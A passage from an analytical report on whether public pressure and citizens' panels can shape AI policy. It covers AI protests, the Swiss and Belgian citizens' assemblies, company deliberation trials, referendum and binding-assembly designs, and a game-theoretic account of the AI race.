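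Commercial interest is harder to assess. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and Basu reports that its leaked prospectus laid out a path to a value above $2 trillion. Alberto mentions in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some people read Amodei's essay as marketing for the sale. He also thinks other companies will struggle to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. A slowdown that bound everyone would suit these two leading companies, and Amodei promised that it wouldn't mean "sacrificing commercial advantage". Commercial interest could explain why he wanted companies to slow down together, but it explains less well why he wanted them to slow down at all, since a company that only wanted to impress investors could have kept quiet about losing control of its product.

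Security officials, worried about what new models could do, had already slowed releases more directly than any protest. Besides the temporary ban on two Anthropic models, they forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers, according to Fortune (2026).

The White House accord is the best evidence that public pressure can change AI policy. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes the companies' promise to build technology "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public". Trump signed the accord five weeks before the midterm elections, when most adults disapproved of his handling of AI. But Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that calls for regulation were mounting and that the White House "apparently went in the other direction". The accord may have been both a response to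 public pressure and an attempt to make stronger rules seem unnecessary.

A surge in public concern can't easily explain why executives changed their tone in September. In late September, about as many Americans thought AI was moving too fast as had thought so in February, and the September march in San Francisco was smaller than the one in July.

Campaigning could have had a slower effect. Michaël Trazzi had spent months asking lab heads to promise to stop if the others did, and Amodei's plan also depends on companies acting together. Employees may have signed their letter more readily because protesters had made the idea familiar. Amodei mentions the 2023 call for a pause only to say that it "made little sense back then", because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones.

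In *Overton window shift amnesia*, Elmore argues that people make dismissals like this because, once opinion has shifted, they forget that they used to think otherwise. Her example is that many Americans have forgotten their discomfort at seeing two men hold hands. If she is right, the people a campaign has persuaded will often give it no credit. But their denials aren't evidence that it succeeded, because people it never influenced would deny its influence too.

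### Evidence that would show an effect

Dates can at least rule out some claims of influence. Waging Nonviolence credits activists who rallied around Robert Williams with forcing San Francisco to ban facial recognition. Police wrongly arrested Williams, a Black man in Detroit, in January 2020 because of a facial recognition error. San Francisco had already passed its ban in May 2019.

PauseAI could test its theory by copying the Michigan experiment. It could divide Britain's 650 Members of Parliament at random into two halves, organise letters from constituents to one half, and count how many in each half then support a particular measure. If a fifth of them would have supported it anyway, chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than about six points. The experiment would therefore detect an effect as large as Michigan's 12 points, but it could not distinguish an effect of two or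 three points from chance. PauseAI would have to give up half its letters for a few months, but the result would persuade donors far more than a confident forecast would.

Researchers can't yet estimate the effect of AI protests by comparing places where it rained with places that stayed dry, because that would need marches in hundreds of towns on the same day. PauseAI's protests in May 2024 took place in 14 cities, too few to separate the effect of the weather from other differences between them.

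Campaigning and the Hugging Face break-in may have worked together, which makes their effects harder to separate. Social Change Lab argues that trigger events mostly amplify movements that already exist. Because news of the break-in reached countries at the same time, researchers could compare how much governments changed their AI policies in countries with and without an active PauseAI group. They would have to account for volunteers' tendency to start groups where people are already worried.

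None of these methods would work for the companies, because they are few and watch one another closely. The best evidence about them would be internal messages from before July 2026 in which executives discussed protests, letters or polls while deciding how fast to go. Even those might not settle whether public pressure changed the companies' decisions, just as White House documents haven't settled whether the nuclear freeze campaign changed Reagan's policy.

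## Whether ordinary people can judge AI risk well: results of citizens' panels and company trials

Marches and letters can show politicians how strongly people feel about AI, but not how well they would judge it if they had time and evidence. Pull the Plug demands binding citizens' assemblies, which assumes people would judge it well. Since 2023, governments, universities and AI companies have asked several thousand people for their views on AI, usually after they had heard from experts and debated with one another. The participants mostly gave sensible advice about chatbots, jobs, deepfakes and privacy, but none of the organisers asked them whether anyone should build superintelligence.

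### Selection by lot

A group's conclusions can depend on who takes part. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie describe an experiment in which residents of two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, discussed climate change and two other political questions with people from their own city. The liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, and disagreement within each group fell. A citizens' panel is supposed to avoid this by mixing people who wouldn't normally meet. Choosing members by lot also makes it hard for campaigners to fill the room with supporters, as opponents of GM crops could in Britain in 2003.

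A lottery can still leave a minority out. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a randomly chosen panel of 40 people has about a 13% chance (0.95⁴⁰) of including none of its members.

| Seats | Members of the minority expected | Chance of having none |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.2 | 29% |
| 40 | 2 | 13% |
| 60 | 3 | 5% |
| 100 | 5 | 0.6% |

These figures assume that everyone picked agrees to come, which never happens. If members of the minority were half as likely as other people to agree, they would make up only about 2.5% of the pool, and the chance of a panel of 40 including none of them would rise to about 36%.

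A small panel is also unreliable on close questions. If 45% of the population supported a policy, a random panel of 40 would still begin with a majority in favour about one time in five.

Organisers of citizens' assemblies adjust the selection lottery so that the members resemble the population. For a Swiss assembly in 2025, the Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses, 734 people answered a questionnaire, and 177 of them offered to attend for four days. The organisers then drew 40 people, adjusting each volunteer's chance of selection to balance the group by age, sex, education and politics. *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (EPFL AI Center, 2026) reports that 44% of those who answered the questionnaire had a university-level education, compared with 49% of the volunteers and 38% of the final 40. People on the political right made up 11%, 7% and 8% of the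 same three groups.

The adjustment corrects only for traits that organisers measure, and they don't measure people's willingness to spend two weekends talking about AI.

### What the Swiss and Belgian panels recommended

The AI Center at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL) held a citizens' assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025 with the University of Geneva. Its 40 members heard from experts and two members of parliament, chose five issues, and agreed on 20 proposals. They wanted a federal office for AI, long-term research funding, a label for work made by humans, a levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses, and a task force against cybercrime. They used the saying "AI, good servant, bad master" to mean that AI systems shouldn't make people's decisions for them.

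The Belgian government had organised a longer panel in early 2024, while it held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU. It sent 16,200 letters, received 1,170 positive replies and chose 60 people, who met over three weekends. Members received €320 and free childcare, and only three dropped out. The presidency's *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence Within the EU* sets out the panel's nine messages. The main one was that AI should help people without replacing them. Members also thought the EU's AI Act was wrong to treat deepfakes as a low risk, that humans must stay responsible for decisions in medicine and war, and that Europe should lead efforts to reach global agreements on AI.

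Neither panel asked for AI to slow down. The Belgians wanted Europe to invest more and decide faster, and they worried that global agreements might hold Europe back and benefit other powers. The Swiss thought AI was developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics", but concluded that politicians should act faster. These results give campaigners some reason to doubt that a citizens' assembly would vote for a pause, although neither panel was choosing between pausing and continuing.

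Smaller juries have also mostly accepted AI with conditions. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reports that 24 people who met between September and December 2024 made 25 recommendations on AI in Irish healthcare. They called for strong laws and wanted AI always to work alongside humans, but also saw it as a "defining opportunity for Ireland".

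The Swiss and Belgian panels could only advise. The Belgian members asked officials to follow up on their work, and the organisers arranged for the federal government and EU institutions to respond at a ceremony that May. The organisers also invited the press to every weekend, but hardly any journalists came. In Switzerland the organisers published the proposals to inform politicians, none of whom had promised to act on them. Marcel Salathé, co-director of the EPFL AI Center, would like to repeat the exercise nationwide, according to the center's *AI, good servant, bad master*.

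### What the companies tried

Meta has run the largest trials. In October 2023 it brought together 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States for a weekend of online discussion about how chatbots should behave. It worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and used the lab's method, deliberative polling. People answer a survey, read a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, discuss the proposals in small groups, question a panel of experts, and then answer the survey again. A control group of 1,108 people took both surveys without the discussion.

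Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) report in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* that participants cared a great deal about being told what a chatbot was doing. Depending on the country, 52% to 62% were happy for people to use chatbots to help with their relationships if the other person knew, but only 18% to 29% were if the other person didn't.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. People submitted rules on a website and voted on one another's. Anthropic turned the popular ones into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. It then trained one model on the public's list and another on its own. The two lists overlapped by about half. Landemore writes that the model trained on the public's principles was less biased in some areas than the standard one.

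This is the only one of these trials in which the public's answers demonstrably changed a model. But it's weak evidence about deliberation, because the participants voted on each other's suggestions without discussing them. The trial also tested whether the model was biased, which is easier to measure than whether the public had chosen good rules.

OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme gave $100,000 each to ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to develop ways of asking the public how AI should behave. One team tried small video discussions with an AI moderator. The programme produced prototypes, but OpenAI didn't commit to using any of them.

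### What became of the company trials

In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Broxmeyer (2024) promised that Meta would hold a similar forum in more countries, which it did in October 2024. Stanford CDDRL's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) describes how nearly 900 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed how much AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as booking a flight for a user, should do without being asked. A later forum on wearable AI devices involved 550 people in the United States and India, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables*.

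In November 2025 Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta for a forum on AI agents with 503 people in the United States and India. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google weren't among the six companies. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that participants liked agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial tasks. They became more open to the riskier uses if the agent had to get the user's approval before finishing. The lab planned another round for 2026 with more companies.

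Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* calls public consultation "an important step" but doesn't commit the company to adopt any of its findings. That puts the forum on the consultation rung of Arnstein's ladder, even though its participants deliberated far more carefully than people who fill in a government questionnaire.

Anthropic went back to writing its constitution without the public for the January 2026 version, but it has asked its users for their views. In 2025, according to Landemore, an AI interviewer asked nearly 81,000 of them in 159 countries, within a week, how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. But each person talked to a machine alone, and people who avoid Claude could not take part. *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* describes the Collective Intelligence Project's work with the group of companies around Meta on how far people trust agents.

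Landemore, who advised OpenAI's programme, complains that it stayed far smaller than the company's reach could support. In 2025, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people about how its models should behave and changed some of its published rules in response. But a company with over a billion users could ask far more people and let them discuss the answers.

### How people's views changed

The Belgian organisers and Meta's researchers asked people the same questions before and after the discussions. The researchers who studied the talk about AI risk at Harvard did the same with its audience, which was not chosen by lot.

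| Event | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian panel | "I trust artificial intelligence", average out of 5 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| | AI's development "worries me", average out of 5 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| | AI is a threat to employment, average out of 5 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Meta, 2023 | AI has a positive impact: Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% |
| | Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| | Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| | United States | 49.8% | 54.4% |
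| Harvard talk | Median chance of existential catastrophe | 50% | 70% |

The Swiss organisers also found that assembly members saw AI more favourably by the end. The shift was statistically significant, but the final report doesn't give its size.

People who attended events run by a government, a technical university and an AI company became more positive about AI, while people who attended a talk about extinction became more afraid of it. Nate Soares, who argues publicly that superintelligence would kill everyone, co-wrote *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The simplest explanation is that people moved towards the views they heard. But the events differed in many other ways, including who attended, so nobody can tell how much of the difference the speakers caused.

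Familiarity may explain some of the participants' warmth towards AI. The Belgian panel began with demonstrations of 15 uses of AI. In Meta's forum, the share of American participants who had tried ChatGPT or a similar tool rose from 60% to 71%, and people who have just found a tool useful might well think better of it.

The Belgian figures require particular caution because the panel had no control group, so news or habituation could have changed people's answers. The fall in concern about employment is also hard to reconcile with the members' own report, which lists rising unemployment, loss of pay and a threat to many professions among the risks.

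Becoming more positive about AI didn't make people less strict about it. Participants in Meta's forum became less willing to let chatbots use past conversations without telling the user. On a scale from 0 to 10, their support fell by 1.1 points more than the control group's in Brazil and by 0.6 points more in the United States. Companies that hope to win people over through public discussion may find that people like the product more but also want tighter rules for it.

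The control group makes this stronger evidence than the Belgian panel, but weaker than a proper experiment. Everyone in both groups had said they were interested in taking part. But only 39% of those invited to the discussions attended and finished the second survey, while 74% of the control group finished it. People who were busy or bored, or who disliked the briefing, may have dropped out of the discussion group but not the control group.

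### Whether anyone asked about extinction or a pause

All the proposals in Meta's 2023 forum were about how chatbots should treat their users. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* lists other exercises on AI agents and the reliability of information. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a national exercise the lab held in October 2025, in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions in areas such as jobs and housing. Anthropic's participants wrote rules for a chatbot that the company was going to build regardless of what they said.

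The Swiss assembly came closer to the subject. In a survey before it met, 63% of the 734 respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, and 40% chose preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI as one of their two priorities for Swiss policy. The assembly members said they wanted to limit how much AI systems can decide on their own. But none of their 20 proposals would stop or slow the development of more powerful systems, or do much to keep such systems under control.

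The organisers are only partly to blame for that, because the Swiss and Belgian members chose their own themes. The Belgians compared AI with nuclear weapons when they called for global agreements, but they wanted those agreements to cover ethics (including the use of AI in war), the climate and social justice. This fits Coleman and colleagues' finding that people think extinction matters but rank it below everyday problems. One Belgian member wrote a poem saying that the genie was out of the bottle, an image that witnesses and senators also used in Washington. If most of the other members agreed, they may have seen no point in discussing whether to stop.

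The speakers probably mattered too. A panel that spends its first day learning how AI works, what resources it needs and what Swiss companies and universities are doing with it is unlikely to raise the risk of human extinction on its own.

There is some evidence that ordinary people can discuss a system that doesn't exist yet. *Deliberating the Algorithmic Future* describes a jury of Brussels residents who considered an imaginary AI system for sharing out electricity during a shortage. The researchers used fiction and AI-generated pictures to help the jurors imagine it. Organisers could use the same methods for discussing superintelligence, though it is much harder to picture than a power cut.

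### Who picks the question and the experts

Organisers can steer a panel by how they frame its task, even without telling members what to think. The Belgian team suggested that members discuss how AI might develop rather than recommend what the EU or anyone else should do. The team reasonably wanted to avoid technical details that would soon be out of date, but its instructions would have made it awkward for the panel to call for a pause. The six companies asked "How should AI agents be used?", which assumes that they should be used.

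Salathé gave the main introduction to AI at the Swiss assembly, and he helps to run the centre that organised it. The members later recommended secure funding for AI research and named EPFL as one of the places that should get it. They might have recommended this anyway, since 57% of the people surveyed beforehand trusted universities to develop AI responsibly and only 10% trusted technology companies. The members gave EPFL 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality, but they could only judge the fairness of what they heard, so the score doesn't show whether any arguments were left out.

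Outside academics and civil society groups checked the briefing for the 2025 forum on agents, and some of them answered participants' questions. The Belgian panel had an oversight committee. Neither safeguard guarantees that participants will hear from people who want to stop AI development. A stronger safeguard would let each side choose some of the speakers, as the parties to a court case call their own witnesses. The residents' board in Cambridge came close to this in 1976 when it heard scientists on both sides.

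About 93% of the Belgians and 97.5% of the Swiss who were invited by letter to join a citizens' panel didn't offer to attend. The Belgian panel also had fewer poorly educated members than the organisers wanted, although they had sent half the letters to people in less favourable circumstances. Payment and childcare do bring in people who would otherwise stay away. Parliaments are far less representative than these panels, but voters can remove a member of parliament they dislike, so an unelected panel depends more on resembling the public.

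The complaint that these exercises bind nobody is harder to answer. Petit and Oleart accuse the EU of using its panels for show, and a company is even freer to do this, because it can announce a forum, praise the participants and keep only the results it likes. Advisory trials can still be worth holding, since it is sensible to test a method before giving it real power. But that defence gets weaker each year that the companies keep testing without giving the public any power.

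### How well the participants judged

Participants in Meta's 2023 forum did learn about chatbots. The share of American participants who knew what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate, which is to state something false as though it were true, rose from 34% to 50%. In Germany it rose from 40% to 60%. But after the forum only 37% of the American participants could pick out an accurate description of how chatbots work, up from 30%, and no country reached 50% on that question.

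Ordinary people could still judge AI risk well despite these scores, just as someone can judge a speed limit well without knowing how an engine works. But the scores suggest that a weekend is too short to prepare anybody to assess the technical evidence on whether an AI system will stay under control. The four months the Cambridge board took seem a more realistic standard for such a decision.

The recommendations are mostly sensible and rather general. Participants in several trials asked for conditions a careful regulator might set, such as telling users when they are dealing with a machine and letting them approve important actions. The Belgian participants also acknowledged that they hadn't reached a fully developed view on how AI would change the economy, and proposed a separate panel on the subject.

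The panels also made mistakes. When discussing war, the Belgians described AI systems as rational and free of emotion, and hoped they might sometimes choose to stay out of a conflict. This overrates the systems, because a model can pick up people's prejudices from its training data and make confident errors of its own. The Swiss asked for a new federal office, secure research funding and more money for sports clubs and theatres, but apart from the levy on AI providers they said little about who would pay. Politicians also make promises without saying who will pay, and nobody has given legislators the same briefing and compared the results.

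It matters which question about AI risk a panel is asked. Researchers disagree greatly about the chance that a new model escapes human control, and there is no reason to think that 40 newcomers would estimate it better. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* argues that assemblies are exceptionally well suited to deciding how much risk to accept, partly because that doesn't depend on quick technical diagnosis. This argument is sound but incomplete, because the two questions are hard to separate. People who think the risk is 0.01%, for example, have little reason to consider carefully whether they would accept a 10% risk.

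Researchers could test whether the choice of speakers determines a panel's answer by asking eight panels what chance of extinction would be acceptable in return for what benefits. People who fear superintelligence would choose most of the speakers for four panels, and people who want to build it would choose most of them for the other four. If all eight panels settled on limits between 0.1% and 1%, the answer would probably reflect the members' own values. If the first four said 0.001% and the others said 5%, the choice of speakers would have determined the answer, and nobody should treat a single panel's verdict as the public's.

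## Mechanisms that could give citizens a binding say

Citizens' panels on AI have so far given advice that officials and companies were free to ignore. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 63% of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction until safeguards are in place, but notes that few people have explained what a more democratic system would look like. Existing proposals range from a national assembly to a consultation of the whole world. Most would face these difficulties: companies release new models every month or so, keep their most advanced work secret, can move it across borders, and sometimes run the consultation themselves.

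### A national citizens' assembly

An Irish parliamentary committee on AI has asked for a citizens' assembly twice. The first request was one of 85 recommendations in its first interim report, according to RTÉ, and the second came in June 2026. SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report* gives the assembly's purpose as "inclusive public dialogue and democratic input on AI policy and ethics". In Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the committee's vice chair, James Geoghegan, supports the idea, citing likely changes to jobs and teenagers' worries about online safety. He doesn't mention losing control of AI, so an Irish assembly might well discuss the same subjects as the Swiss and Belgian panels.

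The prime minister, Micheál Martin, explained in Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann debate. Question 3* (2025) that the two houses of the Irish parliament would convene the assembly by resolution and that it would work independently of the government. Members would vote on recommendations, but ministers and legislators would decide what to do with them. When reporters asked Martin in October 2026 about workers AI might displace, he spoke of a forum for trade unions and other stakeholders, according to LBC's *Government does not ‘envisage’ public sector job displacement because of AI* (2026). His answer doesn't rule out an assembly, but such a forum would be a very different body.

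Pull the Plug wants a citizens' assembly whose decisions have legal force. After the London march in February 2026, a coalition of campaign groups asked the British government to "back binding Citizens’ Assemblies on AI and implement their decisions", according to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026). An earlier petition, which demanded that ministers enact every recommendation of such an assembly, closed with 85 signatures, far below the 10,000 needed for a written reply (Parallel Parliament, *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*).

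The British Parliament can repeal any law it passes, so it can't permanently bind itself to an assembly's decisions. But before the assembly met, it could pass an Act under which the assembly's proposals would take effect on a fixed date unless the House of Commons voted to stop them. Elected politicians would still make the final decision, which answers much of the objection that nobody can vote an assembly out. They would, however, have to reject the proposals openly rather than ignore them.

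An assembly like this could decide which AI systems companies may sell in Britain, what they may train in British data centres, and what the government should ask for in treaty talks. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so British law could apply to at least one frontier developer, although Google could move the work abroad. No Irish or British law could stop OpenAI from training a model in Texas.

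### What Ireland and France did with their assemblies' advice

Two Irish assemblies helped bring about major changes in the law. The first had 66 citizens chosen by lot, 33 politicians and a chair, and the government promised to respond to each of its reports within four months. In 2013 its members voted for same-sex marriage, which 62% of voters approved in a referendum two years later. A later assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended much wider access to abortion, and 66% of voters chose to repeal the constitutional ban in 2018.

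The assemblies' votes didn't bind anyone. Ireland can't amend its constitution without a referendum, so the voters' decisions were binding, but the government chose whether to hold a referendum and what to ask. In 2024, after an assembly on gender equality, the government put forward two amendments on family and care. The government's wording on care was weaker than the assembly had recommended, and voters rejected both amendments by large margins.

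Most AI policy wouldn't require a constitutional amendment, so an Irish assembly on AI would probably have more in common with the one on drug use. That assembly finished meeting in October 2023 and submitted its report in December. After the report was published in January, the two houses of parliament were to refer it for further consideration, according to Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann debate. Questions 8–15* (2024). In *Citizens' Assembly on Education*, Ó Cathasaigh asked the then prime minister how to prevent such reports from being "idly left on a shelf". The prime minister replied that governments had carried out many assembly recommendations. Ó Cathasaigh also asked when the government would convene the assembly on education it had promised.

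France made a much bolder promise. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron asked 150 citizens chosen by lot how to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030 in a socially just way. He said he would pass their proposals "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or straight into regulations. The members produced 149 proposals. Macron rejected three immediately, including a lower speed limit on motorways, and ministers and legislators weakened many others. For example, the members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half. A planned referendum on protecting the environment in the constitution never took place because the two houses of parliament couldn't agree on the wording. At their last session, the members gave the government's response an average of 3.3 out of 10.

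Macron's promise had no legal force, and he decided himself whether he had kept it. The convention still influenced French law, but members who felt cheated could only complain. They formed an association to defend their proposals, but it had no large body of voters behind it. *AI and Democratic Publics* similarly criticises researchers for concentrating too much on temporary panels chosen by lot and too little on lasting democratic publics. PauseAI's constituency would be one such public if it grew large enough, and an assembly's recommendations might need its support.

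The Canadian province of British Columbia made a firmer commitment. In 2004, its government asked 160 citizens to recommend a voting system, and promised in advance to put their choice to a referendum. It held the referendum, and 57.7% voted in favour, but the reform failed because the government had set a threshold of 60%.

Governments sometimes adopt a panel's advice without any such commitment. *Cyber Ambassador Taiwan*, Audrey Tang's website, describes how proposals from 447 Taiwanese citizens on deepfake advertisements became law with support from several parties. But few people defend scam advertisements, and a commitment matters most when a panel recommends something powerful people dislike, such as slowing down AI.

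### Referendums

A government or legislature can call a referendum, and in some places citizens can call one by petition. The law determines whether the result is binding. Austria's vote kept a finished nuclear plant closed, and the charter amendments in Ohio's towns bind local officials, but the 1982 votes for a nuclear freeze were only advisory.

California might be the best place to try a referendum on frontier AI, because OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco and Californians can put a proposed state law on the ballot by petition. Legislators generally can't amend a law passed this way unless the law itself allows it. Such a law could require a licence for training the most powerful models. Companies could avoid this by training elsewhere, unless the law covered everyone selling AI in California. Congress could also override it.

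A ballot paper also leaves little room for detail. The question "Should AI development pause?" doesn't specify how long the pause would last, which companies it would cover, or whether China would have to stop too. It would be more useful for voters to authorise a conditional pause years before it was needed, and a referendum's slowness would then matter much less.

Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, proposed giving randomly chosen citizens a role in governing AI. Landemore would now combine assemblies with referendums where possible. Ireland's experience supports this combination, because assembly members can work out the options before everyone votes. But voters who weren't in the assembly still have to learn about the issue, while networks like Leading the Future can spend millions on persuading them. As a partial remedy,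 Oregon has had about two dozen randomly chosen residents study a ballot measure and write a page on it for the official voters' guide in several elections.

### Choosing the rules that models follow

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes using the American government's buying power. A council of 100 randomly selected citizens would choose three constitutions for AI models, and a company would have to train a model on one of the three before selling it to the federal government.

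The members would take a three-month course on AI and then serve for two years. They would select constitutions from candidates submitted by AI companies, research organisations and any member of the public who gathered 100,000 signatures online. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, would check the candidates for gaps and risks. It could also reconvene the council and suggest amendments if the models' abilities outgrew the rules. The next council could keep, amend or replace its predecessor's choices.

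This design works well even when companies release models often. A company releasing a model every four to six weeks would release 17 to 26 models during one council's term, and the same constitutions would apply to all of them.

The council's power over companies is harder to judge. Companies could legally ignore it if they gave up federal contracts. Frazier expects few to do so, but Anthropic refused a Pentagon contract in early 2026 because of its terms. A company could also train one model for the government and another for everyone else. Frazier hopes that other large customers would come to prefer models that met the government's standard, which is plausible for banks and hospitals but less so for people who want a chatbot with fewer restrictions.

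The council would decide how models behave but could do little to stop a company from training a more powerful one. A candidate constitution might require models to refuse to help design their successors, but the company could still use a model with different rules in its own laboratory. The council's influence also depends on models following their constitutions. Frazier considers these documents very effective, but OpenAI admits that it doesn't yet know how to keep AI aligned while automating AI research.

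### Asking the whole world

Landemore's proposal for the world as a whole has three tiers, each slower and more thorough than the one before.

- **AI-run consultation.** Companies would use their own chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models would turn the answers into a draft global constitution within months, and show where regions disagreed.
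- **Online deliberation.** People from many countries would discuss and correct the draft with one another in real time, with AI moderators. Meta tried something similar in 2022, when nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries discussed harassment in virtual reality.
- **Assemblies.** Governments would hold local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible. The United Nations would then convene a global assembly that could approve, amend or replace the draft.

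Landemore acknowledges the consultation's weaknesses. She cites an investigation by The Economist in which many of 25 leading models held more extreme values than the average person in 88 countries, and they tended to flatten the world's moral differences. If such models summarised humanity's answers, they might distort them towards the models' own values. The sample would also be badly skewed, because OpenAI, Google and Meta don't offer their chatbots in China.

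No court could enforce the finished document. Landemore compares it with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and activists cite even though many signatories violate it. The United Nations adopted that declaration in 1948, but the treaties that gave most of its principles legal force did not take effect until 1976. A similar delay would be far too long for frontier AI.

Landemore also expects countries that refuse to take part to face penalties, such as exclusion from joint safety research or from deals to share chips and computing power. This threat would work poorly against the United States, the country that matters most. It has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with 15% for China and about 5% for the European Union, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). Other countries have some leverage, because Taiwan makes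 most of the advanced chips and a Dutch company makes the machines for producing them. But using it would risk a serious quarrel with Washington over a document that no court could enforce.

Some organisations are trying to connect public deliberation to the United Nations. Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to put community assemblies and global citizen deliberation "at the heart of international AI governance". Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, and groups in India, Uganda and Chile. In July 2026 it published recommendations for the next UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum where governments discuss AI. In September it held workshops to design a toolkit for local assemblies.

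Communities would convene these assemblies themselves, so the campaign could reach people whom national governments ignore. But governments at the Dialogue would decide whether to listen, and the Dialogue can't order companies to do anything. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, recognise this problem. They describe a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly, launched in 2024 with backing from Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu, and call for "institutional docking", a formal connection to bodies that hold power. Without that connection, even an excellent global assembly would remain on the consultation rung of Arnstein's ladder.

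### The stag hunt

In September 2026 Landemore and Tang suggested that a global assembly could instead help rivals trust one another enough to slow down.

Landemore and Tang see a race among American companies inside a larger race between the United States and China. Fear of China is the companies' main argument against binding rules at home, so ending the international race would also make the domestic one harder to defend. Landemore and Tang compare both races to the stag hunt in a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, where a group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a poor but certain meal. They would all rather have the stag, and each leaves only if they expect someone else to.

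To make the argument precise, the table gives invented payoffs to country A for each combination. Country B's payoffs mirror them.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 4 | 0 |
| A races | 2 | 2 |

Suppose A thinks B will slow down with probability *p*. Slowing down is then worth 4*p* to A on average, while racing is worth 2 whatever B does. A should therefore slow down if 4*p* is greater than 2, that is, if B is more than 50% likely to do the same. Whether both countries are slowing down or both are racing, neither gains by switching alone, so they can stay stuck in a race that neither wants.

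More rivals make a slowdown harder. Suppose a slowdown works only if all seven of a company's competitors join it, and each is 90% likely to do so independently of the others. The chance that all seven join is 0.9⁷, or about 48%, so the company should race even though it trusts each of them quite a lot.

Landemore and Tang therefore argue that rivals need assurance more than coercion. For that, each rival needs a way to verify what the others are doing, and all of them need a witness they believe. The evaluators that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to let in can't be that witness if the labs hire them and write the thresholds they apply, because their reports wouldn't reassure a competitor, let alone a foreign government.

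The argument fails if a country would rather race while its rival slows down than have both slow down. Suppose racing against a rival that has slowed down is worth 5 and the other payoffs stay the same. A then does better by racing whatever B does, getting 5 rather than 4 if B slows down and 2 rather than 0 if B races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and assurance doesn't solve it, because A would do better by racing even if it were certain that B would slow down.

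Someone would then have to change the payoffs. A penalty of 2 for racing while the other side slows down, such as losing access to chips, would reduce the payoff from 5 to 3. Slowing down would make sense again if B were more than about 67% likely to slow down too. An assembly couldn't impose that penalty on a superpower, though governments acting together might.

It isn't clear which game the United States and China are playing. Someone who believes that uncontrolled superintelligence would destroy the winner too should see a stag hunt, whereas Trump's "whoever wins AI, wins" describes a prisoner's dilemma. The behaviour of companies and governments can't easily settle the question, because a player in a stag hunt will also race if it fears that the other will. According to *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026), OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 so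 that it could relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. That change is consistent with either game, as is Dario Amodei's position, reported in Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), that a slowdown among democracies can't go further than America's lead over China.

**What an assembly would add.** The Korea Times calls for checks against secret development, independent tests of dangerous capabilities, and shared monitoring of incidents. Engineers and inspectors can use these measures to establish whether a company is keeping to an agreed limit, but not to determine what the limit should be. The Korea Times also notes that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set their own thresholds for extra caution, without a common benchmark. An assembly could choose a common threshold, and it would have a better claim to do so than the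 companies the threshold restricts.

Landemore and Tang's idea of the assembly as a trusted witness is less convincing. A Chinese general who doubts an American inspector's report is unlikely to believe it because a hundred lay people have read it. An assembly might embarrass a democratic leader who broke a public promise, but Xi Jinping doesn't face that pressure from voters. Its membership could also be a problem in Washington, because an assembly of 100 with seats allocated by population would have about 17 members from China and four from the United States.

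### Which decisions suit lay people

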